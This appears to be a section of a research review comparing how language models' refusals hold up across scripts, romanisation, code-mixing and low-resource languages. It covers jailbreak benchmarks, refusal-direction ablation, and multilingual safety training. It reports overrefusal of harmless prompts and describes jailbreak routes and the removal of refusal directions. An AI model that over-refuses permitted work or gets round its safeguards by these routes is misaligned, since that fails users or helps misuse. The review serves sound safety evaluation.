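In IndicJR, the benchmark for 12 South Asian languages, romanised writing seemed to make models safer. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report an average "jailbreak success rate" of 0.77 in Bengali script and 0.41 in romanised Bengali across 12 models. The rate fell in all 12 languages, from an average of 0.76 to 0.42.

The contrast with Bin Safi's results appears even in Gemma 2 9B, which both studies tested, so the choice of models does not explain it. In Bin Safi's test, the model's refusal rate fell from 97% in Arabic script to 42% in Arabizi, which looks like a loss of safety. In IndicJR, its jailbreak success rate fell by 64 points under romanisation, the largest apparent improvement of any model.

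The prompts and the metric are more likely causes. IndicJR compared scripts using its structured reply format and harmless tasks wrapped in jailbreak-style instructions, and it counted a model's declaration that it would comply as a successful jailbreak. The rates of 0.77 and 0.41 therefore don't measure unsafe answers, since a model that complied was helping with a harmless task. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri do describe a harmful request in Odia that several models answered in native script but often refused when it was romanised. They don't report refusal rates by script for harmful requests in general.

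When a model is confused, the two metrics can also move in opposite directions. In Bin Safi's test, the share of replies that were not refusals rose from 6.8% in Arabic script to 74.6% in Arabizi, while the share that addressed the request fell from 5.6% to 5.0%. A researcher who counts missing refusals would conclude that Arabizi is much more dangerous, even though the compliance rate barely changed.

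IndicJR's published figures don't show how much of its drop came from confusion. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri write that they counted malformed replies as abstentions, which would lower a model's success rate. But Llama 3.1 405B has a success rate of 92%, and only 67.5% of its replies to the wrapped tasks were in a valid format. The two figures can't both be shares of the same replies, so the success rate probably leaves out some malformed ones.

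*BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on comprehension. It tested six models on the same unsafe Bengali prompts in native script, in Latin letters and mixed with another language. LLM judges checked whether the models complied with prompts they should have refused. For prompts that were offensive but did not ask for harmful help, the judges checked whether the models replied suitably, which usually meant giving a useful answer.

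| Model | Complied with harmful prompts: Bengali script | Complied with harmful prompts: romanised | Suitable replies to offensive prompts: Bengali script | Suitable replies to offensive prompts: romanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44.2% | 53.0% | 84.7% | 83.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.3% | 29.6% | 76.4% | 73.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 37.3% | 41.1% | 80.3% | 79.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.2% | 40.5% | 81.5% | 85.4% |
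| TigerLLM | 39.8% | 21.9% | 75.8% | 32.8% |
| Command A+ | 32.0% | 17.8% | 71.0% | 25.2% |
| Average | 35.8% | 34.0% | 78.3% | 63.3% |

The average compliance rate hardly changed, because four models complied more often with romanised harmful prompts while Command A+ and TigerLLM, a model specialised in Bengali, complied much less often. The four models still handled offensive prompts about as well as before, but the replies of the other two became much worse. Kabir and colleagues think that these two failed to understand the romanised text. If so, romanisation reveals weaker refusal in models that can read it but makes the other models look safer than they are.

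In one example of the first pattern, GPT-4.1 mini refused to write political misinformation when asked in Bengali letters, but wrote a persuasive script about a candidate when the same request was written in Latin letters.

The direction of these changes is more reliable than the compliance rates. The two main judges agreed only 48.2% of the time on whether a reply had complied, and a third model settled most of the disputes. Depending on the model and script, 5% to 22% of replies to harmful prompts gave substantial or direct help, so many of the replies counted as compliant offered little. LLM judges may also grade romanised replies poorly. When Sharma and colleagues compared an LLM's grades with those of native speakers, the LLM gave one romanised reply 10.4 out of 12, while the native speaker gave it 3.

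### Minionese: four kinds of prompt in 18 languages

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) compared a wider range of changes in wording and script, using 385 AdvBench requests in 18 languages, including English, and three small open models. It presented each request as a plain translation, in a different script, in a mix of languages, and as a translation made awkward by repeated machine translation. The table shows the share of replies that were not refusals for three combinations of language and model.

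| Language and model | Plain translation | Awkward translation | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 48% | 99% |
| Korean, Aya-Expanse-8B | 14% | 51% | 98% |
| Yoruba, Qwen2.5-7B | 75% | – | 0% |

Ifebi and colleagues removed incoherent replies, then counted every remaining reply that wasn't a refusal as a success. They judged coherence by a reply's language, characters and length, so fluent text on an unrelated subject could pass. These figures, which the paper calls attack success rates, therefore don't measure how often replies were unsafe.

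Other tests of Llama-3.1-8B show how much this matters. Minionese reports an attack success rate of 100% for plain translations into Yoruba, while Gaikwad, who used different prompts and a classifier that looked for unsafe content, found a rate of 9.3%. For romanised Hindi, Minionese reports 99%. Bin Safi tested Hindi romanised with ITRANS and found that the model failed to refuse about 91% of requests but gave specific harmful content in only 4.5% of its replies.

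The Yoruba result also raises doubts about whether the change of script explains the results. Yoruba already uses Latin letters, so the conversion should change little apart from accents. It is hard to see why that would take Qwen2.5-7B from 75% to zero. The researchers attribute the overall pattern to differences between scripts, but for languages like Yoruba, a fault in the prompts or the scoring seems at least as likely.

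Awkward translations may have reduced refusals because the new wording makes harm harder to detect, as Ifebi and colleagues suggest. Another possible reason is that repeated translation can change the meaning of a request, as some of the errors in MultiJail did.

Mixed-language prompts reduced refusals even in languages with very little web text. Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse 82% of the mixed prompts in Yoruba and 85% in Zulu, while Aya-Expanse-8B failed to refuse 62% in each language. But a program assembled these prompts, so the results don't show how the models would respond to people who mix languages.

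### Machine-made and natural mixing

People who mix languages tend to follow patterns, such as keeping the grammar of one language while borrowing nouns from another, or switching when the topic changes. A program that replaces individual words can break these patterns and produce sentences that no speaker would write.

To make BanglaShield's mixed prompts, a program replaced an average of about 40% of the words in a Bengali prompt with English, Hindi or Urdu ones, without checking the grammar. In one harmless prompt, a customer asks how to get help from a seller. The program replaced the Bengali word for "help" with the English word "for", so the question no longer made sense. It also dropped the Bengali ending that the word for "seller" needed. Kabir and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't follow the grammar of natural mixing and that nobody checked the mixed prompts by hand.

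In *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (2025), bilingual participants worked through a map task with a chatbot that mixed Spanish and English. They enjoyed the task less and did worse at it when the mixing was random or ungrammatical, as in *la fork*, which puts a feminine article before a word whose Spanish equivalent is masculine.

Mixing languages had little effect on the models in BanglaShield. The average share of suitable replies was 78.3% for prompts in Bengali script, 77.0% for mixed prompts and 68.0% for romanised ones. Because naturally mixed sentences make sense, they might be easier for models to handle, or they might expose more failures. IndicJR doesn't help settle this, because its "mixed" prompts alternate lines of native script and Latin letters within one language.

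### Dialect and everyday speech

None of these four tests reports separate refusal results for dialect. IndoSafety comes closer, as it found that models gave more unsafe replies to colloquial Indonesian than to formal Indonesian.

BanglaShield includes prompts from BanglaSafe, which are written in formal, colloquial and institutional Bengali and based on Bangladeshi court records and news reports. In Bengali script, the six models replied suitably to 53.9% of these prompts, compared with 83.3% of those from MultiJail, which come from English. Romanisation lowered the MultiJail figure to 64.0% but left the BanglaSafe figure almost unchanged, at 53.1%. The sets cover different harms, and Kabir and colleagues don't separate the colloquial prompts from the formal ones, so the difference may be due more to local content than to style.

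## Why does refusal learned in English not always carry over?

A model can often read and write a language that its safety training barely covered. *Jailbroken* (2023) calls this kind of problem mismatched generalisation. Pretraining, the first stage of training, uses a huge and varied collection of text and gives a model many abilities. Safety training uses a smaller and less varied set of examples, so it doesn't cover some of those abilities. The model may then follow a harmful request in a form it learned during pretraining, without applying what it learned about refusing in safety training.

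One example in the paper is Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. Large models probably learned it in pretraining, and they sometimes followed encoded requests that they should have refused. In the paper, this is a reason to be cautious about how far safety training extends, including to other languages.

Mismatched generalisation explains how a gap can arise, but not what goes wrong inside the model. The model may fail to recognise a Swahili request as harmful, or it may recognise the harm and still not refuse. A model that can't recognise the harm needs to learn more about the language, while one that recognises it may need only a small adjustment. The replies can look the same in both cases, so to tell the failures apart, researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt.

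### The refusal direction

Each layer of a model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the list has 3,584 entries. Researchers give a model harmful and harmless prompts, average the lists for each group at a chosen layer, and subtract one average from the other:

refusal direction = mean activation for harmful prompts − mean activation for harmless prompts

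Suppose the lists had only two entries, averaging (5, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The refusal direction would be (4, 0). The further a prompt's activation lies along this direction, the more it resembles the harmful group.

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that this direction affects behaviour in English. When the researchers removed it from the activations, models largely stopped refusing, and when the researchers added it, models refused harmless requests. If the same direction controls refusal in every language, safety training in English should at least partly carry over.

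### Do languages share a refusal direction?

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that many languages share a refusal direction. The team, which is not the one behind XSafety, used Google Translate to turn English prompts into 13 languages: German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch, Japanese, Polish, Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic, Thai and Yoruba. The resulting dataset, PolyRefuse, has 572 harmful test prompts per language. The researchers tested models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, translated the replies into English and used a classifier to label them as refusals or compliance.

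Removing the English direction made the models comply far more often in the other languages. Directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well. In the three models tested this way, compliance rose to around 90% or more in almost every language.

Adding the English refusal direction to Gemma 2 9B cut its compliance with harmful prompts to zero in most languages, but only to 28% in Yoruba. Before the change, the model complied with 56.6% of the harmful prompts in Yoruba, compared with 0.4% in English. "Compliance" here covers every reply that isn't a refusal, so the 82.9% that Wang and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-8B in Yoruba is not the rate of unsafe replies.

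Models can share a refusal direction across languages and still refuse less in some of them. The team attributes this to the activations for harmful and harmless prompts lying closer together outside English, which weakens the signal to refuse. They measured the separation with the silhouette score, which is higher when two groups are compact and far apart. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German. But separation measured this way can't fully explain the differences in refusal, because the score was higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German, even though the model refused only 17.1% of the Yoruba prompts and 96.5% of the German ones.

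Ivanova (2026) points out in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* that Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language of the 14. Ivanova repeated the test on Qwen2.5-14B in Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. Results in Belarusian were much like those in the original study. Removing the English direction raised compliance from 24.7% to 99%, and adding it lowered compliance to 1%. In Bashkir and Tajik, the model already complied with about nine in ten harmful prompts, and adding the English direction reduced this only to 41% and 43%.

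Ivanova also calculated directions from the Bashkir and Tajik prompts. Where compliance is already high, it has little room to rise, so the study measures how much of that room each change used up:

effect = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

An effect of 1 means that removing the direction eliminated refusal. Removing the Bashkir direction lowered compliance in Bashkir itself from 88% to 72%, an effect of about −1.3. Ivanova concludes that directions from languages with very weak refusal do not reliably control refusal in any language.

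The figures support a slightly weaker conclusion, that the Tajik direction may be a noisy version of the one other languages share. Removing it raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 72%, about 63% of the largest possible increase.

### Can a model recognise harm and still not refuse?

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* argues that models often recognise harm in low-resource languages but fail to act on it. In tests across 23 languages, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters refused an average of 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. Gemma 2 9B's refusal rate fell much less than the others', from 94.5% to 70.3%, while Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 85.6% to 28.8%.

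The researchers calculated one direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in all 23. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt had at least an 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. However, harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower overall.

Suppose a model refuses any prompt with a score above 5. Harmless prompts average 0 in both English and Swahili, while harmful ones average 8 in English and 4 in Swahili. The Swahili scores still distinguish the two groups, but the model doesn't refuse a typical harmful Swahili prompt because its score is below 5. Real models don't have such a simple cut-off, but the researchers describe this kind of failure.

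If the researchers are right, adjusting the cut-off should help. They set a new cut-off for each language using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples, then strengthened the direction for prompts that scored as harmful and removed it for the rest. They judged the result by refusal selectivity, the refusal rate for harmful prompts minus the rate for harmless ones. In the low-resource languages, the adjustment raised selectivity from about 34 points (43.9% − 9.8%) to 54.5.

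*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), a study of one multilingual model, also distinguishes recognizing harm from refusing. In the model's middle layers, the directions that marked harm in English and in Indian languages were nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). The change in activations that accompanied refusal was almost at right angles to the harm direction and was largest in later layers. A model like this could detect harm about equally well in several languages and still refuse more reliably in some than in others.

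In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) question whether the models recognise harm. The harmless prompts in the 23-language study were ordinary instructions, which differ from harmful requests in wording as well as intent. A high score could therefore come from detecting alarming words rather than understanding the request.

To test this, they trained a classifier on a model's activations for English prompts and applied it to nine other languages. In one version, the harmless prompts were everyday instructions. The other used XSTest, a benchmark in which harmless questions resemble harmful ones, such as how to "kill" a computer program. The table for Qwen2.5-7B shows the chance that the classifier scored a harmful prompt above a harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5.

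| Language | Everyday harmless prompts | Harmless prompts that sound harmful |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

With everyday prompts, the classifier worked almost perfectly in every language. With similar-sounding prompts, it got much worse in Telugu and Swahili and was barely better than guessing in Amharic. A second model, Aya Expanse 8B, gave similar results.

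Some of the drop may come from translation. A small machine-translation model produced the prompts, and it could easily lose the difference between killing a program and killing a person. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals. The back-translations from Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese matched the originals about equally well, but the classifier's score fell by 0.21 in Telugu and by no more than 0.04 in the other two. This makes translation a less likely cause, but the check compares whole prompts, so it could miss a single mistranslated word that makes a harmless question harmful.

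How models divide text into tokens may also matter. Qwen2.5-7B used about eight tokens in Telugu for each word of the English original, compared with about one in Mandarin, and the higher count might weaken the signal by the end of the prompt. Hindi doesn't fit this explanation well, because it needed slightly more tokens than Amharic but lost far less accuracy. Nine languages were too few to separate the effect of token count from that of resource level.

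The two studies are compatible if models detect harm only roughly in low-resource languages. A model might distinguish a Swahili request for poison from a Swahili request for a recipe, and a lower cut-off could then restore many refusals. But if it can't distinguish the request for poison from a safety question about poison, the lower cut-off would also block the safety question.

### How much of the English signal survives in four African languages?

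In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) found very little of the English signal in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Their dataset, LoDNA, is based on Do-Not-Answer, a set of English questions that models should decline to answer. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the questions, then rewrote them to suit local culture and ways of speaking. Comparing the literal and localised versions shows whether local content weakens the signal further.

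For each language, the researchers subtracted the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. They then measured how much of this difference pointed in the same direction as the English one:

retained signal = (English direction · other language's direction) / (English direction · English direction) × 100%

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding the results. If the English direction is (4, 0) and the Swahili one is (1, 3), the top line is 4 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 4 and the bottom line is 4 × 4 + 0 × 0 = 16, so the retained signal is 4/16, or 25%. The Swahili prompts also differ strongly in the second entry, but this doesn't affect the result because the English direction's second entry is 0.

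For literal prompts in Llama, the calculation gives:

- Swahili: 4.73 / 17.32 ≈ 27%
- Hausa: −0.24 / 15.23 ≈ −1.6%

The negative value means that harmful Hausa prompts differed from harmless ones in a direction slightly opposite to the one in English. The next table shows the retained signal for three models.

| Language | Mistral: literal | Mistral: localised | Llama: literal | Llama: localised | Qwen2.5: literal | Qwen2.5: localised |
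|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | 1.9% | −7.4% | −7.6% | −1.2% | 0.5% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −2.9% | −1.6% | −3.7% | 1.0% | −2.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | −7.7% | 27.3% | 27.7% | −1.1% | −2.3% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 2.4% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 6.6% |

Only Llama in Swahili retained more than 10% of the English signal, and half of the 24 values are negative. Results for literal and localised prompts never differed by more than about three percentage points. The signal was already weak for literal translations, so local content doesn't explain the weakness.

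These results are hard to reconcile with the 23-language study, which also tested a Qwen2.5 model in Swahili and Amharic. In that study, harmful prompts usually scored higher than harmless ones along the shared direction, whereas in LoDNA, literal harmful prompts scored slightly lower on average. The studies used different prompts and calculated their directions from different languages, so the refusal direction may depend heavily on the examples used to calculate it.

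The retained signal also does not show how often a model refuses. Oppong and colleagues measured activations in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and did not calculate how often the replies were harmful. They estimated that the models had about a 1% chance, on average, of beginning a reply with a standard refusal phrase. The probability was highest in Hausa, at 3.6% for literal prompts, and only 0.2% in Swahili, which had the strongest signal in Llama. These probabilities are averages over several models, and a model can also refuse in other words or in another language.

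Poor comprehension may explain part of the weak signal. Native speakers who read the replies found repetition, unexpected switches between languages and corrupted Amharic script. But they also found a fluent Swahili reply from Mistral that complied with a harmful request, which suggests that the model understood the request and still didn't refuse.

The papers disagree less about universality than their titles suggest. Wang and colleagues claim that languages in which a model already refuses reliably share the refusal direction. Small models don't refuse reliably in Hausa or Twi, so the LoDNA results don't contradict this claim, but they are evidence against extending it to every language a model can read.

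### Does training in more languages close the gap?

If safety training covers too few languages, developers can add more. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, compared English-only training with training in 12 European languages. They started with two Llama 3.1 models whose refusal direction other developers had removed. They then trained the models on pairs of replies to harmful prompts, teaching them to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer.

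Language models wrote the prompts and replies for this dataset, RefusEU, in each language. The test set has 1,400 prompts per language. The table shows average unsafe rates for a lower-resource group of languages (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian) and a higher-resource group that includes English.

| Model | 8B: higher-resource | 8B: lower-resource | 70B: higher-resource | 70B: lower-resource |
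|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal removed | 59.77% | 58.99% | 67.17% | 68.69% |
| Then trained in English only | 1.76% | 3.29% | 1.17% | 9.06% |
| Then trained in six higher-resource languages | 2.56% | 3.85% | 0.59% | 5.18% |
| Then trained in all 12 languages | 1.06% | 5.98% | 0.17% | 0.77% |

English training largely carried over to other languages in both models. In the larger one, it still left an average unsafe rate of 9.06% in the lower-resource languages, with 19.80% in Slovenian. Training in all 12 languages reduced that average to 0.77%. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training only in English is not enough. The smaller model doesn't fit that conclusion as well, because English-only training gave it a lower unsafe rate in these languages than training in all 12 did.

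English-only training also reduced the share of the smaller model's replies that were in the user's language, by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A Slovak speaker might therefore receive a safe reply in a language they can't read.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of adding languages. The 12-language training set had 34,668 examples, compared with 2,889 in the English one, so some of the improvement may come from having more data. And because the models had been through safety training before losing their refusal direction, restoring refusal may have been easier than teaching it for the first time.

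### Using a model's English answers to train it

Another approach has a model learn from its own behaviour in English. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used two copies of the same model. The "teacher" copy received a harmful request in both English and another language, and was told to reason in English and answer in the other language. The "student" copy received only the request in the other language and learned to match the teacher's word choices. The method needs translated prompts but no pre-written replies.

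The training prompts came from XSafety and covered English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. The researchers then tested the models on MultiJail in ten languages. They counted both unsafe and invalid replies as failures.

| Model and language | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, ten-language average | 21.21% | 2.03% |
| Llama-3-8B, Swahili | 69.52% | 4.13% |
| Qwen-3-8B, ten-language average | 21.68% | 10.04% |
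| Qwen-3-8B, Swahili | 94.92% | 67.62% |

Llama improved greatly in Swahili, although the training included no Swahili prompts. Qwen's failure rate in Swahili stayed high mainly because it often couldn't write usable replies. One variant of the method brought that rate down to 63.81%, made up of 57.14% invalid replies and 6.67% unsafe ones.

Qin and colleagues also tested a method based on the refusal direction that Wang and colleagues had studied. It didn't help on MultiJail, where Llama's average failure rate rose from 21.21% to 22.35% and Qwen's from 21.68% to 23.53%. Even if languages share a refusal direction, using it to repair a model may be difficult.

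The self-distilled models kept most of their ability on tests of knowledge and mathematics, but those tests don't measure whether the models also began to refuse harmless requests.

### Training on prompts made from templates

Neuwinger and colleagues trained models on prompts they made by filling the blanks in translated request templates with new terms. The full dataset has more than a million prompts in 44 languages, including harmless versions of the harmful requests. The models learned first from example replies, then from comparisons between better and worse replies they had generated themselves.

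The next table gives results before and after both stages. The harmful and harmless prompts come from the team's multilingual version of HarmBench. PolygloToxicityPrompts is an external benchmark for toxic text, where lower scores are better. GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Model | Unsafe rate | Harmless prompts refused | PolygloToxicityPrompts | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 4.4 → 6.1 | 84.0 → 68.5 |
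| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 7.0 → 5.7 | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 4.7 → 5.8 | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 7.8 → 6.1 | 80.2 → 72.4 |

The unsafe rate fell for all four models, even in languages missing from the training data. All four also got worse at mathematics. The team thinks this may be due to the quality of the general instructions they mixed into the training data. Olmo refused far more harmless prompts than before. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, since human reviewers agreed that a prompt was harmless in only 65% of the cases they checked.

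Results on outside tests were less consistent. Llama and Apertus-8B did worse on PolygloToxicityPrompts, while the other two improved. All four improved on a test from the Aya project, but their unsafe rates were already 2.1% or lower.

### Does training in standard Arabic help people who write Arabizi?

*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) provides the clearest test of whether refusal carries over between ways of writing. The team trained five models on harmful requests machine-translated into standard Arabic, along with harmless requests and helpful answers. The harmless examples were essential because all five models, when trained only to refuse, soon refused more than 80% of harmless prompts.

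The tests used the prompts that Arabic speakers had written for AraSafe, mostly in standard Arabic. They also included a smaller set of 210 harmful and 520 harmless prompts converted into Arabizi.

| Model | AraSafe: harmful refused | AraSafe: harmless refused | Arabizi: harmful refused | Arabizi: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 86.2% → 92.3% | 19.4% → 16.5% | 70.0% → 74.8% | 45.0% → 43.3% |
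| Fanar-1-9B | 74.7% → 90.0% | 28.8% → 14.0% | 43.8% → 53.3% | 3.3% → 2.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.6% → 92.8% | 10.6% → 22.0% | 83.8% → 88.6% | 49.6% → 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 71.1% → 92.8% | 9.5% → 22.6% | 22.9% → 34.8% | 14.6% → 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9% → 92.4% | 8.3% → 18.6% | 30.0% → 43.3% | 8.3% → 11.2% |

On AraSafe, refusal of harmful prompts rose to about 90% for all five models. Training on translated data therefore carried over to prompts that Arabic speakers had written, at least in Standard Arabic. In Arabizi, refusal of harmful prompts also rose for every model, but on average by only a little over half as much, and no model reached 90%.

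Llama's high refusal rate in Arabizi partly reflects general caution. Before training, Llama already refused about 50% of the harmless Arabizi prompts, and ALLaM refused 45%. Training raised Llama's rate to 57.1% and barely changed ALLaM's. It made Llama more likely to refuse in Arabizi but slightly worse at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones, and Llama's refusal selectivity fell from 34.2 to 31.5 points.

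In a human check of all the forms of Arabic, 44 replies to harmful prompts were not effective refusals. Of these, 25 were harmful, nine mixed a refusal with some help, six were confused or irrelevant, and four redirected the user safely. The study has no reliable breakdown for Arabizi, where Bin Safi found that models often replied off topic.

The Arabizi results are also less certain than the others. The automatic judge agreed with human labels on only 77.5% of the Arabizi replies, and annotators rated 22 of 30 converted prompts as natural or mostly natural. Zbib and colleagues suspect that training only on translated standard Arabic limited the improvement, but they didn't train a model on Arabizi to test this.

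### When training and test prompts are too similar

If a benchmark resembles a model's training data, the model's score can improve more than its safety for users does. Translated training prompts and benchmark prompts may share a formal style, a translator's habits and a set of mostly Western harms, even if no prompt appears in both. The model may learn to refuse requests that look like those translations but still answer the same requests when they are written in dialect or Latin letters.

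Suppose that training reduces a model's unsafe rate from 15% to 2% on formal translated prompts, but only to 10% on other kinds of writing. A test made up of formal translations would report 2%. If 60% of the harmful requests from users are in dialect or romanised, the rate they experience is:

0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.8%

The benchmark would be correct about its own prompts, but would understate the unsafe rate for users by more than a factor of three.

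In RefusEU, the training and test prompts came from the same process, and the two classifiers that selected the training data also graded most of the test replies, so any blind spot in them could affect both the data and the grades. On two outside tests of toxic text, every version of the training helped, but English-only and multilingual training differed little. Neuwinger and colleagues kept the original HarmBench requests out of their training data, but the same language model prepared the templates for both training and testing.

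The evidence for self-distillation has a similar weakness, because XSafety and MultiJail both consist mostly of translations. The improvement in Swahili shows that refusal can spread to a new language, but not that the model would refuse harmful requests worded the way Swahili speakers write to a chatbot.

The Arabic study avoids much of this problem by training on translations and testing on prompts that people wrote themselves. After training, Qwen2.5-7B refused 92.4% of harmful prompts on AraSafe but 43.3% in Arabizi, so testing on AraSafe alone would still have overstated its safety for people who write in Arabizi. Zbib and colleagues recommend testing a model separately in every script and dialect its users are likely to write.
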